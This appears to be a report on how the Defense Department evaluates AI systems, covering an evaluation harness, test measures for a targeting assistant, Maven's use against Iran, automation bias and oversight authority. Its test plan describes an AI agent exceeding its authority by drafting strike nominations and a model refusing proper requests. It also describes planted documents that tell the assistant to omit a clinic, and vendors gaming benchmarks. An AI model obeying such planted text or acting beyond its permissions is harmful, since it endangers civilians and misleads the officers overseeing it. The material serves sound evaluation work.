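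$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one group finds 60 faults and another finds 50, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, and those still undiscovered are usually the hardest to find. Still, a hospital would learn more from this estimate than from a total of 800.

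CDAO promised that the pilot would produce sets of test questions for judging future models and a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. It does not appear to have published either. In November 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* still described the study behind the 800 findings as unpublished. Red-teaming frontier models was still on Johnson's list of tasks in 2025, but the most visible later step was an attempt to automate the tests.

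### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that gives different models the same tasks under the same conditions and scores their answers. DIU's partner in the project, called Mystic Depot, was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The two agencies want to use the harness across many programmes.

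DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes the parts of the evaluation harness that DIU asked for. An interface connects the harness to a model, an engine runs the tasks, a scoring system measures the results, and a reporting layer presents them. Another part takes in new models and tests them automatically as they appear. The harness must work on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, explains that the design is "pluggable", so a tester could replace one company's model with another's without changing anything else. DIU required that the design not favor any vendor or type of model.

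Companies responding to Mystic Depot also had to propose a method for writing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. Agencies must be able to apply the method to any mission, at any level from unclassified to top secret. Two years earlier, a contract reported in CDO Magazine's *DoD AI Office Partners with Scale AI to Create Benchmark Tests* (2024) had already covered tests of language models tailored to the department's needs.

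A benchmark for the assistant would start with its mission, helping officers decide whether a building is a lawful and useful target. Developers would divide the mission into measurable tasks, such as finding the relevant reports, recognising that three of them come from one informant, and noticing signs of civilians. They would then write realistic reports and questions, decide what counts as a good answer, and set a baseline. ExecutiveGov reports that the baselines should come from open models and that the scores must distinguish different levels of performance.

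DIU wants three kinds of trial: people working alone, the AI working alone, and the two together. The aim is to find out whether the combination does better than either, or

$$S_{\text{team}} > \max(S_{\text{human}},\, S_{\text{AI}})$$

where each $S$ is a score on the same mission. Suppose officers alone spot 80% of the clinics and schools in a set of files, the assistant alone spots 85%, and officers with the assistant spot 83%. The assistant has helped the officers, but the officers have also thrown away some of its correct answers. The Federation of American Scientists recounts a similar problem in a DARPA programme on air combat, where test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Officers can also trust a model too much. To keep the comparison fair, testers need to rotate the files so that no officer sees the same one twice.

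The harness must also simulate poor networks. If the assistant loses its connection to one of three databases, it should tell the officer which reports it could not search. Returning a fluent summary of the other two without this warning would be dangerous. Testers could cut the connection in half of the runs, chosen at random, and record how often the assistant clearly warns the officer.

In automated red-teaming, software generates and adapts the attacks. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, a civilian study from 2026, describes software that tested 15 models in this way for robustness, privacy and bias. In each test, an AI agent started from the same medical question, read the model's reply, and changed its next message to make a violation more likely. It stopped when the model broke a rule or after a fixed number of attempts. A program like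 this can repeat thousands of attacks on every new version of a model, which 200 doctors can't do. However, it can only detect the kinds of failure its designers described, so a department would still need some doctors.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) gave companies until 24 March to respond, less than two weeks after the notice appeared. On its *Work With Us* page, DIU tells companies that awards under this process often come within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant an award by late June. As of early December 2026, there was no public notice of an award and no report that any agency was using the harness. DIU may have signed a contract without announcing it.

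### Assessing the intelligence assistant

The department has not published a test plan for a targeting assistant. The table below lists one reasonable set of measures and who is best placed to judge each answer.

| What testers ask | Measure | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | Share of the important facts that it states correctly | Two intelligence analysts, working separately |
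| Is any content fabricated? | Share of claims that the cited reports do not support | Checking software, then analysts on a sample |
| Can hostile text change the answer? | Share of runs in which a planted document has the effect its author wanted | The red team, comparing runs with and without the document |
| Does secret information leak? | Number of answers that contain information above the user's clearance | Security officers, helped by a text search |
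| Are refusals appropriate? | Share of proper requests refused, and of forbidden requests answered | Targeting officers and military lawyers |
| Does an agent exceed its authority? | Share of runs with an action outside the permitted list | Software that reads the activity log, then a security officer |

To measure accuracy, analysts first read a set of reports and list the facts that a good summary must include. Two of them then mark the assistant's summaries without knowing which model wrote them. If each analyst marks 90% of answers as correct, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance alone, so actual agreement of 90% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. In that case, the analysts should settle what "correct" means before anyone compares models.

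Fabrication needs a separate measure, because a claim can be true without support in the reports, and a claim with support can be false if the report is wrong. The rate per claim can also look deceptively small. If 2% of claims are fabricated, the fabrications are independent of each other and each summary contains 20 claims, then about a third of summaries contain at least one:

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

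Analysts can't check every claim, so testers may use a second language model to look for unsupported ones. Suppose this checker catches 80% of fabricated claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fabricated, it flags 160 fabricated claims and 490 sound ones. The testers would report a fabrication rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. They can correct the figure if analysts have measured the checker's errors on a sample:

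$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.065 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

The correction works only if the checker makes errors at the same rates on new material. A checker built from the same model as the assistant may also make the same mistakes.

To test the effect of hostile text, the red team plants a document containing an instruction to leave out a nearby clinic. It runs each question with and without that document and counts how often the answer omits the clinic only when the document is present. The team should record whether the search software retrieved the document at all, because a better search filter and a more resistant model are different remedies. It should also repeat the attack, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. An attack that works on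 5% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20.

Leakage is easiest to test with invented facts. Security officers put a made-up code name into several top-secret documents, and testers with only a SECRET clearance then try to get the assistant to reveal it. A text search will catch the code name, but a person has to judge paraphrases and hints. The safest design gives the model only documents that the user is allowed to read, because the model can't reveal a document it has never received. That design depends on correct classification labels. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department announced a trial of AI for managing classification in October 2026. If an AI tool gave a top-secret report too low a label, the assistant could follow its rules and still pass the report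 to an officer who isn't cleared to read it.

Testers need to check both that a model answers proper requests and that it refuses improper ones. A company may have trained its model to avoid questions about weapons, so the model might refuse to estimate the damage a bomb would do to a house next to the target, even though an officer needs that estimate to protect the people inside. But the model should refuse to invent evidence that a building is a military site. Testers should count a vague answer to a proper request as a refusal, because neither helps the officer.

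Some versions of the assistant might be agents that can send messages or change records. Testers should run these in a closed copy of the staff's network, with imitation mailboxes and databases, and record every action. An agent that drafts a strike nomination when the officer asked only for a summary has exceeded its authority. After 300 runs without an unauthorised action, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 1,000 runs a day would produce about ten unauthorised actions, so the agent's network permissions matter more than its test record.

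### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The department has put commercial models into wide use without publishing results of this kind. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, an internal website for commercial generative AI intended for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, with a version of Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. By early May the department claimed 1.3 million users and hundreds of thousands of agents, according to MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms*.

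All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. An Impact Level describes how securely a cloud service stores and processes information, so a model could meet every Level 5 requirement and still fabricate a quarter of its references. Public accounts of the launches mention the clearance but give no results for accuracy, fabrication or resistance to hostile text.

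On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The first seven companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Oracle joined them within hours. The department wants the systems to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and support decisions, much as the invented assistant does. The published accounts of these agreements also describe their purposes but give no test results. The department may have run classified tests, but outsiders can't tell how thorough they were.

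The department also wants to be able to change suppliers, and *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it plans an architecture that avoids dependence on one company. This is sensible, but each change of model requires a new assessment, and the department's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their release leaves little time for one. A working version of Mystic Depot would help a great deal with these assessments.

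The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, shows how a supplier's decisions can affect an assessment. Anthropic would not allow unrestricted use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). A federal judge ruled against the designation in August. The public dispute was about permitted uses, and reports of it don't mention a disagreement over testers' access. But a supplier that can restrict uses by contract, or train a model to refuse certain requests, controls part of what testers are measuring.

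*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the department was still preparing to make that move. Testers could apply little of what they had learned about Claude's weaknesses to its replacements. Officials also described early use of frontier models tuned for the military. Tuning can change how a model refuses, reasons and makes mistakes, so the commercial version's scores may no longer apply. Testers need the exact version that officers will use, and notice before the supplier changes it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create new reporting duties for large AI contractors.

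### The argument over public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are cheap and let a buyer compare many models at once. Anyone can repeat the tests, and independent researchers can find mistakes in the questions. The Federation of American Scientists wants the department to require benchmark results before it awards a contract, keep them in a central repository, and retest models after deployment. It acknowledges that there is no agreed schedule for retesting. Small programme offices that can't afford their own red teams would benefit most, because they could at least reject the weakest models early.

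The main objection is that a public test soon stops measuring what it was meant to measure. Its questions spread across the internet and into the training data of new models. If a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the questions, and would answer a share $s$ of the rest correctly, its score is

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,s$$

With $c$ at 30% and $s$ at 60%, the model scores 72%. A buyer who can't see the training data can't directly tell this model from one that is really better. Testers can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls, but this costs much of the money the public test saved.

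A company can also game a test without copying the answers. It can train its model on similar questions or, like the vehicle's contractor, keep whichever version scores best. Both methods raise the test score more than they improve the model's performance on other tasks.

Secret questions reduce these problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluates advanced commercial models, opened a platform in July 2026 that grades models in selected areas on data it doesn't release elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But when a tester sends a secret question to a model on the company's own servers, the company may be able to record it. This is a good reason for Mystic Depot's requirement that the harness work on isolated government computers. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding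 errors in the test's answer key.

Both kinds of test are of little use unless their tasks resemble the mission. A model that does well on a public law exam may still miss last week's report that a family has moved into a potential target building. The Federation of American Scientists suggests measures closer to military work, including correct identification in satellite images, compliance with the rules of engagement, resistance to poisoned data, and response time when a decision is urgent. Few of these tests can be fully public, because a detailed test of a targeting assistant would show an enemy what the assistant looks for.

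A programme office could reasonably use public benchmarks to reduce twenty models to three, then test those three on secret questions written by its own analysts. It could replace some of the questions every year and release the old ones, where classification allows, so that outsiders could check the test's quality. The final choice of model for the assistant should depend mostly on trials in which targeting officers use the same documents, instructions and permissions that they will have at work.

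## Why is a model harder to assess once it is in operational use?

Before a model is fielded, testers choose the conditions, know the right answers and can repeat a test. Once a unit depends on the model, the conditions and the enemy change, the right answers are often unknown, and the unit may be unable to spare the system for testing. Most of these difficulties applied to assessing the Maven Smart System, which American forces relied on heavily in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and little about its accuracy there is public.

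### What Maven did in the campaign against Iran

Maven gathers intelligence from many sources and displays it on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone images. A user can select a target, compare the forces that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result. A language model, Anthropic's Claude at the time, lets users ask questions in plain English and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

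The US campaign in Iran began on 28 February 2026. On 5 March, Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in all. A Washington Post report, reprinted by The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), gave the same first-day figure. Both figures count all targets struck, however they were identified. Two unnamed sources told the Post that Maven had suggested "hundreds" of targets during planning, with coordinates and an order of priority, according to Oninvest's summary, *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. By August, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) had conflated the two numbers, citing the Post for the claim that Central Command used Claude through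 Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets", which is more than the Post's sources had said.

Officials have confirmed the general picture on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a March video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools sifted data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. In May, CDAO chief Cameron Stanley said the campaign had used Maven to conduct strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). That averages about 342 a day. A White House account of 8 April, cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives a similar total.

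None of these statements shows how many targets came from a model, how many came from lists that analysts had built before the war, or how many strikes would have happened without Maven. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but years of planning and the forces already in the region must also have contributed. Many people worked at once and had probably prepared many of the targets earlier, so a rate of 1,000 a day, or one target every minute and a half, doesn't mean that somebody had a minute and a half to check each one.

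There is little public evidence on accuracy, and most of it is old. Maven's first algorithm was delivered to the Middle East in December 2017. A week into combat trials there, it identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80% accuracy (Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*). *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) reported, citing Bloomberg, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. These were different tasks, so the figures don't show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024.

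The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took charge of Maven's imagery work in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. NGA (2024) then announced a pilot scheme to accredit image models by examining how a programme develops and tests them. It has since invited companies to submit models for a 90-day validation process (ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). Public accounts don't show whether the models used against Iran went through either scheme. Stanley said CDAO was testing its algorithms diligently, but he published no results. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed in the war.

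### New conditions and an enemy who adapts

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell in other surroundings, which probably explains its reported weakness in snow. Iran has large deserts but also high mountains that are often under snow in late February, so one accuracy figure for the whole campaign would reveal little about how well Maven works in either. The models have changed since 2024, and better training data may have fixed the problem. An assessor would need separate results for each kind of terrain to find out.

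An enemy changes the conditions on purpose. It can see which of its vehicles survive and copy what their crews did. Suppose a model detects 90% of uncovered trucks and 50% of trucks under netting. If one truck in ten is under netting, the model detects 86% of all trucks. If crews notice that the netted trucks last longer, and netting spreads to six trucks in ten, the same model detects only 66%.

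Tests before fielding can include camouflage netting, but not the countermeasures an enemy devises after watching the system at work. Published accounts of the Iran campaign do not establish whether Iranian forces adapted to Maven in this way. They very likely tried, since armed forces were hiding from aircraft long before AI.

### Too few confirmed answers

To measure accuracy, assessors need ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the model. On a test range they have it because they placed the obstacles themselves. In a war, someone may check a reported launcher and find that it was a water tank, but assessors will seldom learn about a launcher that the model never reported. They can therefore estimate how often the model's reports are right much more easily than how many real targets it misses.

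Even when a model detects an object correctly, assessors may be unable to establish whether it was a threat. During the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the attack killed two men and that a third lost his arm. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection was correct, but an assessor of the whole system would also need to know whether the vehicle's passengers were a threat, and seven years later the public record still doesn't settle that.

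Shabibi also found that civilian harm rose after the United States introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. But the number of American strikes that Maven assisted is secret, so outsiders can't separate Maven's effect from other changes in the fighting.

Damage assessment can provide some of the missing answers, but Maven helps with that too. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists Maven's three core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing strike damage. If the same mistaken label affects both the choice of a target and the later damage assessment, the assessment will seem to confirm the choice. Assessors need a source that doesn't share the mistake, such as a ground patrol, and they presumably had few such sources in Iran.

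A worked example shows how slowly evidence can build up. All the rates in it are invented. A model recognised 90% of objects correctly before fielding, and its accuracy has now fallen to 80%. The unit compares a sample of the model's answers with confirmed outcomes, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With $p_0$ for the known baseline and $p_1$ for the new accuracy, the number of outcomes it needs is

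$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.3 + 0.842 \times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 85.5$$

which rounds up to 86. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If the unit can confirm two outcomes a day, it needs 43 days. A model that makes 400 recognitions a day would by then have made about 1,720 more errors than it would have at its old accuracy. Smaller drops take much longer to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% would need 316 outcomes, or 158 days.

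Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the confirmed outcomes being a random sample. Troops are more likely to confirm what lies in the open or close to their own lines, where the model may also do best. A unit that repeats the test every morning and stops at the first alarming result will also raise false alarms far more often than 5% of the time.

### Updates and connected parts

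A unit has to start collecting outcomes again with each new version of the model. If the supplier in the example replaced the model every 30 days, the unit would have only 60 outcomes for each version, and its chance of detecting the same drop would be about 68%. Pooling results from several versions would give a larger sample, but it would measure their average performance rather than that of the version in use.

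The Defense Department is moving towards frequent updates. Stanley said in September that the department would rather license software and "iterate inside of that license period" than own it (Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026)). Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models have made testing once and deploying for good an obsolete approach, and they criticise the department's 30-day deadline for deploying new models. Maven's planned switch away from Claude would be a large update.

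Testing the model also gives evaluators little information about the databases and other software around it. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and has added many since. Any two might give different locations for a building or different dates for when somebody last checked it. Another team can also change the format of a feed while the model stays the same.

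On the first day of the campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Defense One, drawing on The New York Times, reports that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found the same history and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. If so, the error was in older intelligence about what the building was, and even a perfect score for Maven's image models would not have prevented the strike.

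Defense One infers that Maven let planners choose targets faster than they could check them. This is plausible, but no published finding shows that Maven nominated the school as a target, or that planners working more slowly would have noticed the mistake. Breaking Defense points out that forces without AI have made similar errors.

### Limited computing, secrecy and dependence

A vehicle at the front may be unable to send assessors the data they need. The supply vehicle's camera takes ten one-megapixel colour frames a second, which is about 30 megabytes a second before compression. A radio link of one megabit a second could carry one in 240 of those uncompressed frames. Compression would help, but the vehicle would still have to select which frames to send. If its software sent only those where the model was unsure, assessors would not see the mistakes the model made with confidence.

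Large headquarters run short of computing too. During the Iran campaign, Maven's classified usage rose 89% from one month to the next. Its language models at one point processed about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. Stanley told a conference, "My biggest fear is, can we keep up?" Evaluations need the same computing capacity as operations, and a commander is unlikely to give the tests priority.

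Secrecy makes it harder to diagnose a failure. The pictures that a targeting model gets wrong are usually classified, so the engineers who built it may not be allowed to see them. An officer could remove the sensitive details before passing a picture on, but those details might be what confused the model. Classified networks also limit which models evaluators can compare. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch on other models. Evaluators would therefore have had trouble finding a rival frontier model on those networks to check Claude's answers against.

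Finally, units come to depend on the system. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and every combatant command uses it. A commander who lent Maven to a red team for a day in March would have lost much of his view of the battle, and a false report planted for the test could have reached a real target list. DARPA's SABER programme avoids both problems by attacking vehicles that are not in operational use, so it can't observe a unit at war.

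### How operators change the result

A Central Command spokesman said that AI did the initial screening of data in the Iran campaign, which freed human analysts for verification (Jewish World Review, reprinting Bloomberg). The protection this gives depends on how well the analysts verify. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

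Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its wrong advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject advice that deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

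*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that measured how readily people give way to bad advice. In each of 12 trials, participants watched a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Their initial accuracy was 72.1%, and it fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of the trials in which the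 robot disagreed.

The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Kahn and colleagues came closer in May 2025, when they asked 236 West Point cadets to classify ten aircraft each as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most trials, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

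The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the civilians in 11.6%. (The paper's summary statistics give 14% and 23%, so the ratio is more reliable than either rate.) Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and suggest that their training may help. But the cadets had also scored 77% in the practice round, while the civilians scored 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the difference may reflect skill at the task.

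The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) rather than still in testing (4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but in the field people may still regard a model as tested after an update or a change of season has made the tests irrelevant.

An officer's habit of deferring can therefore be right one month and wrong the next. Suppose the officer and the model answer the same yes-or-no question and make independent errors. If the model has accuracy $a$ and the officer has accuracy $h$, the chance that the model is the one who is right when they disagree is

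$$\Pr(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}$$

If the officer is right 85% of the time (an invented figure) and the model 90% of the time, the model is right in 61% of the cases where they disagree. Once the model's accuracy has dropped to 80%, it is right in only 41% of them. The officer should then stop deferring to it, but he would not have good reason to until the monitoring in the earlier example had run for 43 days.

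Automation bias can also hide the drop. Maven's users validate the labels that its models attach to images, and a monitoring team might treat their approval as ground truth. If the model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, and analysts approve all of its correct labels and half of its mistakes, the measured accuracy will still be 90%. The team would not detect the drop even with thousands of log entries.

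### Partial remedies

Labelling more outcomes is the simplest improvement. In the example, analysts who checked 20 randomly chosen answers a day would have 86 confirmed answers in less than five days. But this takes skilled people away from other work, and some answers can't be confirmed at all. Software can also monitor the inputs, for instance by raising an alarm when the camera images become much brighter than those in the training data. Such monitoring needs no labels and works within hours, but it will flag harmless changes and miss a painted crate on an otherwise ordinary road.

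A unit needs good logs for either kind of monitoring. A useful log records the input, the model's version and output, what the operator did and how long he took. An investigator could then tell whether the model failed or the operator ignored it, and the unit could report the incident properly. Logs take up storage and radio time, and an enemy who captures them learns what the system can detect. They also omit any target that both the model and the operator missed.

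Analysts could record their own judgement before they see the model's, to keep automation bias out of the log. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a similar measure, a period of deliberation before the advice appears. Requiring more deliberate thought reduced overreliance in a study of meal planning, but they call for research on whether it works when lives are at stake. Supervisors could also add known errors to the queue and count how many the analysts catch. Both measures slow the work, and planted errors need strict controls so that nobody acts on them.

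The model should be retested after any change that could invalidate the old results, including a new model version, a replacement camera, a move to different terrain or a new enemy method. The unit can keep a stored set of test cases and run it on every new version, perhaps overnight. This delays deployment, which is a real drawback when the new version fixes a dangerous fault. The stored cases also become outdated, and gradual changes in the season or the enemy may never prompt a retest.

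Before switching to a new model, a unit can run it alongside the old one on live data without acting on its answers. As in differential testing before fielding, analysts examine only the cases where the two models disagree. If the models agree on 96% of 400 cases a day, analysts have 16 to examine. This is probably the best way to prepare for an update, because the conditions are real and the new model's mistakes do no harm. But it takes roughly twice the computing, and it can't show how operators will respond to the new model, because they never see its answers. It also can't show where a vehicle would have gone if the new model had been in control.

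Operating limits restrict a system to conditions somebody has tested it in. The supply vehicle might drive itself only on known tracks and in clear weather, and Maven's users might have to confirm the current use of every building from a recent, independent source. Users could have caught the error at Minab by following a rule like the second one. Limits reduce what a system can do, often when the unit most wants to use it, and an enemy who discovers that the vehicles stop in snow will attack in snow. Limits also protect only against conditions that somebody thought to list and that the system or its operator can recognise.

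When the system reaches a limit, the unit needs a fallback. The supply vehicle can stop and wait for a remote driver if the radio works and the road is not under fire. Maven's users would have to go back to older methods, but the people needed for that may be gone. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A headquarters with so few targeting staff would work much more slowly without Maven, unless it kept spare staff and regularly practised working by hand.

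## Who in the Defense Department is responsible, and who can halt a system?

The Defense Department officials who can halt an AI-enabled system are mainly the senior official who approves each stage of its purchase, the official who allows software onto a network, and the commander who decides whether to use the system. No single official approves or halts every system. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the test offices know more about how models fail, but for the most part they can only advise.

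The table covers eight of the main bodies. Title 10 is the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

| Body | Legal basis | What it examines | When | Can it stop fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | The department's acquisition instructions | Cost, schedule, design, security and test results | From planning to retirement | Can hold back a release, but a superior can overrule |
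| Authorising official | Federal information security law and department instructions | Security risk to the system and its network | Before connection, and after major changes | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing permission to operate |
| CDAO | Directive 5105.89 and section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act | AI models, and how others should test them | Throughout a system's life | Only for tools it supplies itself; otherwise it advises |
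| Developmental test office (DTE&A) | Title 10, section 133a, through the under secretary for research and engineering | Test plans and engineering results | During design | Mostly advises |
| Operational test director (DOT&E) | Title 10, sections 139 and 4171 | Whether tests are adequate and the system works in realistic conditions | Before full production | Can delay a major programme by rejecting its test plan |
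| Test Resource Management Center | Title 10, section 4173 | Test ranges, laboratories and the services' test budgets | In each budget cycle | No |
| Chief information officer | Title 10, section 142 | Cybersecurity and software rules | Continuously | Indirectly, through the rules that authorising officials apply |
| The services' test commands | Department and service policy | The system in the hands of ordinary troops | During operational tests | No; they report to service leaders |

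A decision authority, usually a senior acquisition official, sits above the programme manager. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes this person as the one who approves each stage and accepts the programme's risk. DOT&E has no comparable power. By law, a major programme can't enter full production until it completes operational testing, and that testing can't begin until DOT&E approves the plan. But a service can still give troops early units of a system, and DOT&E found in fiscal 2025 that some systems had reached the field before their operational tests.

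Suppose a red team stops the supply vehicle with a printed board. The authorising official would probably act on a maintenance port with a default password, because an intruder could use it to reach the network, but may see nothing to assess in a printed board. The Army's test command can report the problem, and DOT&E can tell the Secretary and Congress that the vehicle is not survivable. If the decision authority accepts the risk anyway, the vehicle goes to the company, whose commanders must decide whether to use it.

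For the intelligence assistant, the authorising official is probably the most important check before fielding. A commercial language model under licence is unlikely to count as a major programme, so the law on operational testing would not prevent its fielding. However, the official's authorisation covers the assistant's security and does not establish that it is accurate.

CDAO must both promote AI and assess it. The department's announcement of the office's new name, reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), describes its job as getting AI tools to troops "at speed and scale". CDAO also supports Maven, and the office's head must lead the team that will write the department's standard assessment for AI models. This puts people who understand the systems in charge of assessing them, but those people also have a reason to want good results.

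For the supply vehicle, the department's portfolio manager for unmanned systems may matter more. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assigned this manager to plan a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the manager can already influence funding and testing priorities across the services, and will try out a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. The services keep most of the money and run the programmes.

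### What guidance does a programme manager have?

Lugo and Davis examined whether the department's rules give a programme office enough guidance to buy an AI-enabled system. They followed two hypothetical purchases through the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying software. One was for an AI-enabled targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person. The other was for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The comparison let them separate gaps in the rules that matter for AI from gaps that affect all software.

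They examined five topics for each purchase and rated the guidance on each as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting system, the guidance was explicit on testing but only partial on data, cybersecurity, upkeep and human oversight. For the flight planner, the ordinary rules were generally sufficient on all five.

Under the rules, a programme office must protect its training data and negotiate rights to use them. But the rules don't set a minimum standard for labels or require the office to record where each item of data came from. They also don't clearly require a record that links each released model to its training data, settings and software. If a system makes a bad recommendation, investigators might therefore be unable to tell whether someone had poisoned the data or broken into the software.

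The rules for upkeep have a similar gap. They call for monitoring after purchase but set no threshold for how far performance must fall before the office retrains the model or seeks a new authorisation. An office could treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the tests the model needs. The department has published extensive principles on human oversight, but the pathway has no fixed review to check that an operator can override the system.

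The rating for testing looks generous. Lugo and Davis reached it by reading the binding instructions together with CDAO's advisory frameworks. They acknowledge that an office unaware of the frameworks might plan its tests as if the software always behaved the same way.

The study has other limits. The one author with experience of defence purchasing assigned all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. Both purchases were invented, and the study stopped at the end of planning. It therefore shows what the documents contain, not what programme offices do, and a capable office may manage well with partial guidance.

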